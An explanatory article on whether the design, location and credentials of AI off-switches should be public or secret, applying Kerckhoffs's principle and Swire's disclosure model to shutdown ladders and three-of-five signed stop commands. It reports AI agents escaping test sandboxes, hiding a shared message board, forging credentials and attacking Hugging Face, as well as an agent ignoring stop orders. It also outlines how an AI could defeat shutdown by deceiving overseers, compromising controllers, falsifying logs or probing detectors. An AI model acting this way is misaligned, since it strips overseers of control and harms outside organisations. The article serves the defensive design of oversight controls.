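# Should the location and design of AI off-switches be public or secret?

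## What is an AI off-switch, and what about it could be kept secret?

An AI off-switch is any mechanism for stopping an AI system in an emergency. Bills and news reports often call it a kill switch. The term covers a command that ends one running program, a remote signal that disables a computer chip, and the breaker that cuts a data centre's electricity. Refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic systems that halt a process when instruments detect a hazard, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) puts AI off-switches in the same category.

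Anyone who builds or requires an off-switch has to decide how much to publish about it. Inspectors need to know how the switch works to judge it, and staff need to know where it is to use it. The same information also helps anyone who wants to disable the switch or trigger it without cause. An operator can decide separately whether to publish that the switch exists, which building houses it and what password operates it.

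Some people use "off-switch" more broadly. Testimony recorded on openparliament.ca defines it as the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict the development of powerful AI in general, if the political will exists. Questions about hidden controls and leaked codes concern the narrower sense, which is stopping a particular system that is already running.

### Levels of intervention

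No single button can turn off the strongest AI systems. Companies can turn off individual servers, but these systems run across many computers at once, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort possible off-switches by level, from the physical hardware up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations with technical control of the switch, which may not include the company that developed the AI. Actions at every level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire site. Broader actions tend to disrupt more bystanders.

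The right level also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the criminal's internet address or restrict access to the interface that customers' programs use to reach the model. If an agent (an AI system that takes many steps on its own) has escaped from a test environment unnoticed, stopping it may require several broad measures at once, and coordination among those who control them.

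*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the options in the United States as a ladder of six rungs. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. The second rung involves credentials, which are secrets, such as keys or codes, that prove a command comes from an authorised person.

| Rung | Action | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
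|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
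| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private firms must act, one missed path is enough to defeat the effort, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

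The first rung stops nothing by itself, but the people on every later rung depend on it to know that they should act.

User access has no rung of its own. A developer can leave a model running and block some or all of its users. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which, according to Axios, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Worldwide access returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

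Chips are another point of control. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed processors that would not run without a valid operating licence. In a similar scheme summarised on Slashdot, a regulator would renew each chip's licence periodically, and the chip would stop working or slow down if its licence expired. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and limits on the links between chips among the controls that authorities could impose at data centres.

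Cutting the electricity may be one of the weakest ways to stop an AI, even though it looks like the surest. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They also argue that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Their worked example shows how the earlier rungs can fail first. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity. The original developer has no operational control over the result, so the third rung is unavailable. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of credentials to revoke. Meanwhile, it feeds the firm falsified logs, so the monitoring shows nothing wrong.

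Simple shutdown works in many settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for it to work: people must identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. The second condition isn't met if a system can copy itself to other computers faster than officials can issue an order, and Colgan and colleagues concede that shutdown is then unlikely to help.

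### The events of 2026

The subject became urgent in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly confirmed case of AI models independently carrying out a complete break-in against an organisation that had no part in the test.

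The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were working on a hard test of hacking skill inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. They found a way to leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied software packages, and then to reach the internet through it. On July 4 their activity knocked the service out. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt the board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. On July 13 they obtained a signing key for the package service and forged administrator credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion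 on July 16 without knowing its source. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, on July 19, and OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21. According to the outside investigation that Perez cites, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The intervention in early July was a partial stop. It dealt with the service and the stolen credentials, but the people in charge of the response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing with them. A shutdown control that trusted the signing key used for the forged credentials would have accepted the agents as administrators.

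The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let homeland security officials order large developers to shut systems down. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything, although the sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill on July 23. Its lead sponsor, Ted Lieu, is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived the kill switch from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

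OpenAI published some of its emergency procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paper describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the alarm is false.

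The post also says that the rule covers training by trial and error, and evaluations, when the model can use tools and is at least as capable as one named Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers any tool use. Readers can therefore learn that the default is to pause when in doubt, and that a pause should come within about an hour of the first suspicion if everyone keeps to the targets. The post does not give the detectors' thresholds, the names of the people on call or the command that carries out the pause. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

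### Failure to stop and false activation

An off-switch can fail to stop the system when someone needs it to, or it can be triggered by accident or by someone with no right to use it. Perez illustrates both problems with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and a sudden stop can make other riders fall.

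AI systems have already failed to stop in ordinary use. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored repeated instructions to stop until she cut it off by other means. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent. Because the sample consists of harms caused by AI, it would include few, if any, unnecessary stops. Those could be serious where hospitals or utilities rely on the system.

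Measures that prevent false activations tend to make a switch more likely to fail when it is needed, and vice versa. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three people can trigger a switch. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable and willing in an emergency, and a 1% chance per year of triggering it wrongly, whether by mistake, by malice or because someone stole their password. If any one of them can act alone, a needed stop fails only 0.1% of the time, but the yearly chance of a false activation is almost 3%. If all three must agree, the chance of a false activation falls to one in a million, but a needed stop fails 27% of the time. If two of the three must agree, a needed stop fails 2.8% of the time and the yearly chance of a false activation is 0.03%, a much better balance than either extreme.

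The arithmetic assumes that the three people fail independently, but an adversary would try to make them fail together. Colgan and colleagues make this point about their ladder. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the controls may be compromised, or people may not agree in time that the situation warrants a stop. A capable AI system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people involved.

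OpenAI's pause rule errs on the side of false activation, since doubt leads to a pause. That is sensible for a training run, where an unnecessary pause wastes money and time, but it would be harder to defend for a system that keeps a hospital working.

Keeping an off-switch secret can prevent some failures and cause others. Hiding an escalator's stop button would prevent pranks but delay rescues. Hiding an AI system's off-switch makes it harder for outsiders to trigger it, or to sabotage it in advance so that the system can't be stopped. But fewer of the right people can then find the switch or notice that it has broken, which makes a failure to stop more likely.

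### Eight facts about a switch

How these effects balance depends on which fact is hidden. At least eight are separable:

- Existence: whether a system has an off-switch at all, and at which levels.
- Design: what the switch cuts and in what order, how it authenticates a command (checks that the command comes from someone entitled to give it), and what happens if the line to it goes dead.
- Location: the room, building or network address of the control and of the equipment it acts on. The whereabouts of the AI system's own hardware are a further matter, and can be hard to establish.
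- Trigger conditions: the evidence or event that calls for a stop, and any deadline for acting on it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish lack clear thresholds and a consistent approach to escalation.
- Authorised people: the roles or named individuals who can order a stop.
- Credentials: the keys, codes and passwords that make the order take effect. An operator can replace these after a leak, which is seldom true of a building.
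- Test results: whether the switch and its alarms worked in trials, and how fast.
- Known flaws: weaknesses that someone has found and nobody has yet repaired.

Organisations already publish some of these facts and withhold others. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that organisations should state publicly who can stop a system, what triggers that decision, and which named person or body is responsible for letting the system run. They could do this without publishing a password or a floor plan. Anthropic has released test results for the monitoring that a stop would depend on. Axios reports that when 40 simulated attacks were each run ten times, the monitor caught only eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. The evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has patched. Readers can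 know about these flaws without being told how to exploit the ones that remain.

The separation is imperfect because disclosing one fact can reveal another. A detailed test report, for example, may reveal the design. Using a switch also reveals information about it. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, the public learned that the company had no way to cut off users by nationality.

### Audiences and adversaries

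Anything disclosed to the public also reaches every other audience. Overseers, meaning regulators, auditors, courts and legislatures, need more detail than the public because they must judge whether the switch works. Customers want to know what could interrupt a service they depend on. Other states may want to know who else can turn off the computers they have bought. When two think tanks proposed controls built into chips, Castro (2024) objected in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. Graded disclosure tries to serve these groups without informing attackers by giving each audience a different amount of detail about the same system.

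The AI system itself may read what is published about an off-switch. During the July incident, some agents got online, then found and read the published paper and code for the test they were taking. They concluded that a correct answer would not be enough to pass, and many kept attacking Hugging Face although they already had the answers. OpenAI's scoring differed from the published version, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

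Adversaries differ in which of the two failures they would want. A saboteur would want false activation, to black out a service or extort money by threatening to. The 2024 chip-licence proposal on Slashdot came with a warning that a badly implemented switch could become a target for cybercriminals. A thief stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would want the switch not to activate until the copying is done. After that, the developer's switch does not affect the stolen copy. The thief may also try to break in through the shutdown channel if it carries authority over every server in a cluster.

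A hostile state could want to shut down a rival's AI systems at a moment of its choosing, or to keep a dangerous system running. It also has the resources to spend years learning where the off-switches are. Insiders already have much of the information that secrecy would keep from everyone else, and may have a valid credential too. Some would have commercial reasons to prevent anyone from using the switch.

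An AI system that would be kept from its goal by a shutdown benefits mainly if the shutdown fails. Colgan and colleagues describe three ways it could cause that failure: manipulating the people who would give the order, compromising the computers that would carry it out, and falsifying the monitoring so that no one sees a need for the order. None of these requires knowing the off-switch's physical location. The second does require knowing the design and obtaining credentials, and by July 19 OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's own computing clusters.

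## What does Kerckhoffs's principle require of an off-switch?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. It began as advice about military ciphers, and engineers now apply it to security systems in general. For an off-switch, it means that someone who has read the complete design should still be unable to trigger or disable the switch.

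### Origins

In 1883 the French army was encrypting messages with codebooks. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that it should give them up. He wanted a system that many commanders could use with one another for years, and he listed six requirements for it. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. The system must not require secrecy, and it must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The system must also work by telegraph, be portable and need only one operator, and be easy to use under pressure.

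Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping the tables, codebooks and machines secret. He still expected the key to be secret. If many officers carry a codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if every officer is loyal. The French army therefore gave its codebooks to very few people, and in practice only commanders-in-chief could send encrypted messages. An off-switch with a secret design has the same drawback, because the operator has to limit how many people learn to use it.

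Two of Kerckhoffs's anecdotes resemble the two ways an off-switch can fail. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. Decades later, an encrypted dispatch reached the war ministry in Paris on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away and the minister did not know the key. The minister asked a staff officer to try without it, and he broke the cipher within hours.

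Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, formally assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. He did so partly to keep the mathematics manageable, but he also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He thought it was realistic in the long run, because designers must expect an enemy to find out their system eventually.

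Shannon added that a codebreaker who does not know which type of cipher an enemy uses can treat the type as part of the key. The same reasoning lets us estimate the value of hiding an off-switch's design. Suppose an attacker believes that the off-switch uses one of a thousand plausible designs and can try them all. Hiding the choice multiplies the attacker's work by at most a thousand, which is like adding ten bits to the key. Modern keys often have 128 bits or more, so the operator could get the same benefit by making the key slightly longer.

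Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, applied similar thinking to a whole communications network for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he expected that some people with security clearances would be spies, and he tried to make stolen information too expensive to be worth getting. A mailing-list post, *voice from the past* (1998), reproduces his case for discussing the design openly. Baran argued that designers are more likely to overlook a weakness without scrutiny by "clever minds of diverse interests".

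In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) restated the rule for computer security as the principle of open design. A protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a design, and not on attackers' ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check it before they rely on it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. The same would apply to a control built into every AI chip, since any buyer could take a chip apart.

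### The principle does not require publication

Kerckhoffs's principle only forbids relying on the secrecy of a design, though people sometimes take it as an instruction to publish. A company that built an off-switch that would still work if its blueprints were published, and then kept the blueprints secret, would comply with the principle.

Some of the confusion arises because Kerckhoffs, Saltzer and Schroeder did favour openness. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that the army could teach in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy, partly because officers who understood ciphers would make fewer blunders with them. Saltzer and Schroeder begin their rule with "The design should not be secret." But they note in the same paper that people used to military security disagree. Those people generally accept that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but some would still hide its design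 because secrecy makes a break-in harder and more likely to be detected. Saltzer and Schroeder describe all their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept the military argument up to a point. A system may be harder to break if engineers build it as well as they can and then decline to explain how it works. But they object to using obscurity as the main protection, because it gives a false sense of security. They also think that opacity tends to make systems weaker over time. It is a separate question whether secrecy is worth adding to a switch that is already sound. The legal scholar Peter Swire has tried to answer it with a model of when disclosure helps security.

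Military practice has moved towards open designs. According to Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* (2012), the US National Security Agency resisted them for a long time but now protects classified information with AES, a cipher that cryptographers developed in public.

Publishing the design is not enough to satisfy the principle either. A fully documented stop button that any passer-by can press has no key to protect it.

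### The leak test

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* restates the principle as a rule that security must not depend on keeping secret anything that is hard to change. A castle's commander can change the patrol times overnight but cannot move the walls or the water source, so the castle should be defensible even if the enemy knows where the walls and water source are. The post adds that this is no reason to publish the plans.

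The same reasoning gives a test for each of the eight facts about an off-switch. If the fact leaked tonight, would the switch still work for the right people and no one else? And could the operator easily change the fact? A switch can reasonably depend on the secrecy of a fact only if that fact is easy to change. Otherwise, the switch has to work even when everyone knows the fact.

| Fact | If it leaked tonight | Cost of replacing it | Can the switch depend on its secrecy? |
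|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A sound switch still works, though attackers know to look for it | Impossible to replace | No |
| Design | A sound switch still works, though attackers can study it for flaws | High: new software or hardware, then new tests | No |
| Location | Intruders can reach the control or its cables unless something else stops them | High: the operator must move equipment or build elsewhere | No |
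| Trigger conditions | An adversary can try to stay just below a threshold | Low for a number, high for the policy behind it | Only for numbers, and only briefly |
| Authorised people | Attackers know whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate | Low for a weekly duty roster, high for a few senior officials | Only for the roster |
| Credentials | A thief can issue commands until the operator cancels them | Low, if the operator has prepared replacements | Yes |
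| Test results | Harmless if the switch passed, otherwise a guide to its weaknesses | Impossible to replace, though a repair can make them obsolete | No |
| Known flaws | Anyone can try to exploit them | The cost of the repair | Only until the repair |

Credentials pass the test, unlike a building's address, but they are easy to replace only if the operator has prepared for it. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys at will a deceptive advantage that armies should not count on during a long campaign. The operator needs spare keys, a trusted way to deliver them, and a way to make every copy of the switch reject the old ones.

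The operator also has to notice the theft. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock, where a thief can get at the papers but the damage will reveal the theft. Copying a digital key may leave no such trace. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key six days before the company's monitoring raised an alert. Replacing keys on a fixed schedule limits how long a stolen key remains useful, even if nobody notices the theft, provided the thief can't steal the new key the same way.

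Security researchers already have a procedure for keeping known flaws secret for a limited time, called coordinated disclosure. As Hall and colleagues describe it, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes it after allowing time for a fix. Secrecy does not remove the flaw, so an operator who never repairs it is relying on nobody else finding it.

### A signed stop command

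An operator can build a switch that passes the test from standard cryptographic parts. Suppose it appoints five key holders and decides that any three of them can order a stop. The procedure could work like this:

1. Each holder receives a small device that generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the device. The operator loads the five public keys into a controller, a simple computer wired to the equipment that stops the AI system. Anyone may know the public keys, because working out a private key from a public one should be infeasible.
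2. In an emergency, someone drafts a command that states which system to stop, how to stop it, the current time and a serial number.
3. Three holders read the command and sign it with their devices. A digital signature is a number calculated from the private key and the exact text, so nobody can transfer it to a different command.
4. The holders send the signed command to the controller by several routes. These can be public, since an eavesdropper learns nothing that would help to forge another command.
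5. The controller checks that three different holders have signed, that the command is only a few minutes old, and that its serial number is new. The time and serial number prevent an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again a month later.
6. The controller stops the system and returns a signed confirmation. Restarting the system requires a different set of keys.

An attacker could have the blueprints, the controller's software and all five public keys and still be unable to produce a valid command. Blocking a valid command is easier, since the attacker might cut the cables or tamper with the controller's clock so that new commands look old. The design therefore needs several routes for commands and a clock that the AI system cannot reach.

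Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also apply. They recommend keeping a protection mechanism small enough for people to inspect line by line, which is a reason to build a controller that only stops the system. They would give each key the least authority it needs. A key that can only stop a system is much less useful to a thief than one that also opens every server in the cluster. They also prefer locks that need two keys in separate hands, such as those on bank deposit boxes, because no single accident, deception or betrayal can open them.

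Kerckhoffs would have objected to the number of people involved, since he wanted a cipher that one person could operate. The extra people are worthwhile only if some of them are spares. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed and a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker can use that holder's key. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Who must sign | A needed stop fails | An attacker can cause a false activation |
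|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 1% |
| Any two of five | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| Any four of five | 8.1% | 0.000005% |

If a stop requires three of five keyholders, it fails when at least three are unreachable. The probability is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² for exactly three, plus 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 for exactly four, plus 0.1⁵ for all five, which comes to 0.00856. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 and 0.9 with 0.99 gives the chance that an attacker controls at least three keys, about one in 100,000. Compared with a single holder, a stop is about twelve times less likely to fail when needed, and an attacker is about a thousand times less likely to control enough keys to abuse it. The failure estimate is slightly too low because a compromised holder could also refuse to sign a genuine command. Counting those refusals raises it to about 1.1%.

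### When the key holders fail together

These figures depend heavily on failures being independent. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, found that adding spare parts can make a system exponentially more reliable, but only if whatever disables one part is statistically independent of whatever disables the others.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single event, such as a telephone outage, makes all five holders unreachable. The chance that a needed stop fails then rises from 0.86% to about 1.8%, and adding holders cannot bring it below 1%. The risk of false activation is even more sensitive to shared failures. A 0.1% chance that a manufacturing flaw exposes the keys in all five devices raises that risk from 0.001% to about 0.1%. If the five holders always failed together, having five would be no safer than having one.

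The operator can reduce this risk by choosing holders who work for different employers in different cities, and by giving them devices from different manufacturers. Five colleagues whose keys are all stored on one company network offer little more protection than a single holder, because an AI system that broke into that network could take every key at once.

An adversary can also choose when to strike. In another 1964 volume of the same series, Baran distinguished equipment faults, which occur at random, from enemy attacks, for which planners must consider the worst cases. He would add the two kinds of loss together only if the enemy did not know which parts were already out of order. The same condition applies to key holders. If an attacker learns that two of the five are on a long flight tonight, the other three must all respond, and the chance of a failed stop is 27%. So an operator has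 good reason to hide the duty roster even if it publishes the three-of-five rule. The roster also changes every week, so an old copy is soon of little use to an attacker.

### Licences that expire

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed chip licences that expire. A chip with such a licence stops unless someone renews the licence, whereas a system with a switch that waits for a command runs until someone intervenes.

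The same attack has opposite effects on a command switch and a licensed chip. Cutting the communication lines to a command switch prevents a stop, while cutting the lines to a licensed chip eventually causes one. A thief who has the keys to a command switch can shut the system down, whereas one who has a chip's renewal key can keep the system running after the authorities have decided to stop it.

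| | Switch that stops on command | Licence that expires |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends anything | The system keeps running | The system stops |
| An attacker blocks messages | Failure to stop | False activation |
| An attacker steals the key | False activation | Failure to stop |

Theft of a licence renewal key is also easier to miss than theft of a stop key. Misuse of a stop key shuts the system down, so people investigate, while misuse of a renewal key leaves the chips running as before. The issuer would have to compare the licences in use with its own records to find any it did not issue.

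Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours expiring licences, which let computers run only while the licence is valid. They recommend that systems refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. A mistake in such a system usually results in a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists only what to forbid can let something through unnoticed. But if a licence controls a hospital's computers, an unnecessary refusal may be harmful, despite the name "fail-safe".

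The three-of-five rule is also less attractive for renewal because renewal is a recurring task. If three people had to sign a new licence every day, with the same 0.86% chance of failing each time, the chips would stop without cause about three times a year. A week-long licence, with a new attempt to renew it each day, would almost eliminate these stops if absences were independent from day to day. But a dangerous system could then run for up to a week after someone decided to stop it. The issuer could instead automate the signing, which would mean keeping the key on a computer that is always connected and easier to attack.

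A stolen renewal key is easy to replace only if the chips can be updated to accept a new one. If the manufacturer has built a single permanent public key into millions of chips, the matching private key is very hard to change, and the scheme fails the leak test. If the chips do accept new keys, the update process also needs protection. Axios reports that versions of the necessary technology already exist, but that the think tank believes they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

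A system could have both controls, with the command as a fast stop and the licence as a slower backup if the command never arrived. The two should use separate keys, or one stolen key would defeat both.

### Rocket flight termination

Space launches already combine public standards with secret codes. If a rocket veers towards a populated area, a safety officer on the ground can send a radio command that shuts down its engines or sets off explosives on board. The Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges, publishes a standard for these flight termination systems, RCC 319, which covers the design and testing of components including the radio receivers, batteries and explosives. Anyone can read the standard, but the codes that protect a particular launch are secret.

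Older, basic flight termination receivers respond to fixed combinations of audio tones. These combinations appear in public documents, so someone with a powerful enough transmitter could in principle imitate the command. The designers of the newer Enhanced Flight Termination System left the general method public but encrypted the commands with a key.

A rocket is easier to protect than a data centre in some respects. The flight is over in minutes, so its codes do not have to stay secure for years. The rocket also cannot study the standard or try to deceive the safety officer, as a capable AI system might.

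Since 2017, SpaceX has flown its Falcon 9 with an onboard computer that can end a flight without a command from the ground. An attacker has no radio command to forge or jam, but the system depends entirely on the software and flight limits that engineers load before launch. OpenAI's plan for fully autonomous shutdown would involve a similar tradeoff.

### Switches without keys, and keys that stop working

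Anyone who reaches a circuit breaker's handle can operate it, so there is no key to keep secret. Kerckhoffs's principle can still guide the design of the building around it, which should have locks, guards and alarms that work against an intruder who knows the address. We can't tell from the principle how much security an unlisted address would add. Hiding a breaker is a form of concealment, as is using invisible ink, and Shannon excluded concealment from his theory because he considered it mainly a psychological problem.

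Signatures do not protect the physical end of a computerised switch either. A saboteur could disconnect the wire between the controller and the power supply without forging anything. The controller would still confirm the signatures on the next genuine command and accept it, but the power would stay on. Only inspections and live tests would find the fault.

The mathematics behind a signature scheme can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of its models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use at the time. It takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and the results are easy to check because the code recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice, as *Some notes about Anthropic's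 new results* (2026) explains. Someone who could break an off-switch's signature scheme this way could produce valid stop commands without approaching any key holder.

Anthropic also reported a new attack on a version of AES that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. That attack does not affect systems in use either.

If someone broke an off-switch's signature scheme, issuing new keys would not help, because the flaw would be in the algorithm, which is part of the design. The controller therefore needs a secure way to accept a new algorithm. It could also require each key holder to sign with two unrelated algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both.

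A broken algorithm would be more dangerous in a licence scheme than in a command switch. An AI system trying to stay on could use a forged licence renewal to keep running, but it would have little use for a forged shutdown order. Anthropic's work on HAWK shows that AI models can help find the weaknesses that make forgery possible.

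## When does hiding a defence help the defender?

An operator can keep an off-switch's design secret even if the switch would still work after the design was published. Whether secrecy helps depends on how attackers and other defenders would use the information. Peter Swire, who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, modelled this choice in the early 2000s. He started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other, computer scientists' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships", and concluded that both are often wrong.

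### The four cases in Swire's model

In the model from Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, disclosure has two effects. It can alert attackers to a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by showing them how to fix a weakness or by telling more of them that it exists. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases. The table lists Swire's name for each case and an off-switch example.

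| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders gain a lot | Open Source: a signature algorithm that outside experts can check | Information Sharing: a new flaw in a controller that many data centres use |
| Defenders gain little | Public Domain: the fact that data centres have circuit breakers | Military: the names of the key holders on duty tonight |

The Information Sharing case is the hardest to decide. Every data centre with the faulty controller needs the warning, but an attacker who sees it can exploit the flaw at any centre that hasn't fixed it yet.

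Advocates of open-source software tend to assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, that it leads designers to improve the defence, and that the improvement reaches everyone else who uses it. Swire argued that at least one of these assumptions often fails, so secrecy helps more often than the advocates admit. Army commanders can reliably identify their own side and order it to fix a weakness, so disclosure mostly helps the enemy. Disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many independent users and nobody can contact only the friendly ones or order them to act.

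By this standard, an off-switch inside a single AI company is closer to the military case, since the company knows its own staff and can tell them to fix a flaw. A shutdown mechanism built into chips that thousands of firms buy is closer to the open-source case.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

Secrecy tends to work best against an attacker's first attempt. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrated this with a pit that a homeowner digs in a path and covers with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in. A trespasser who gets past the pit will know to avoid it next time, and one who falls in may still warn friends. How long the trick works depends on how many times people attack, how much they learn from each attack, and whether they tell one another.

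The homeowner can also change the defence by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random between attacks. Even a perfect map of the old pits is then useless, so every attack is effectively a first attack.

Swire thought computer security usually resembles the repeated case, noting that the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks on its computers every month. A company might set traps on eleven of the twelve ways to tamper with a program, so that a wrong choice freezes the program permanently. That would stop someone with one copy, but a hacker with many copies can ruin eleven, find the twelfth way, and post it online.

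Surveillance is different because an attacker can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. The owner can keep benefiting from the secret as long as nobody publishes the camera's pictures.

### How often can someone attack an off-switch?

Emergency stops are rare, so an attacker gets few chances to interfere with one. Probing is much easier. Someone could send invalid commands to the controller, or report a false emergency and time the response. An AI system could behave slightly suspiciously during a test and see whether a pause follows. An operator can make these probes riskier by investigating each one.

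How much an attacker can learn from a probe depends partly on the off-switch's design. If the controller returns different error messages for a forged signature and an expired command, an attacker can work out which checks the command passed. The operator can avoid this by recording the reason for each rejection in an internal log and sending no reply. But a real stop is hard to disguise, and an attacker can see roughly what behaviour triggered it and how long it took. A detector that only records what an AI system does is like Swire's hidden camera, but one that causes visible pauses is more like his pit.

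AI agents may also share what they learn faster than human attackers do. OpenAI's agents, for example, had a shared message board during the July incident. Stopping one agent does little good if the others already know how it was caught. Chip buyers can share information too, and a bypass that works on one chip will probably work on every chip of the same model.

An operator can change some parts of an off-switch within a day, such as an alarm threshold or a communication route. Doing so after every suspected probe would make what the attacker learned less useful in the next attack. But staff would have to learn each new arrangement, and someone who follows last month's procedure may fail to stop the system in an emergency.

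Off-switches also get much less testing from attackers than firewalls do. Constant attacks reveal a firewall's flaws, which its makers can then fix. An off-switch is rarely used, which makes secrecy more effective but also lets flaws go unnoticed for years unless the operator runs drills or pays people to attack the switch.

### Objections from Felten and Shostack

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Swire in *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He thought Swire had slightly missed the point of the cryptographers' slogan. Cryptographers keep secrets too, but they are careful about which ones they rely on. They would rather rely on a secret key than a secret algorithm, partly because keys are easier to change. They can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, whereas nobody can predict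 how hard it will be to guess an algorithm.

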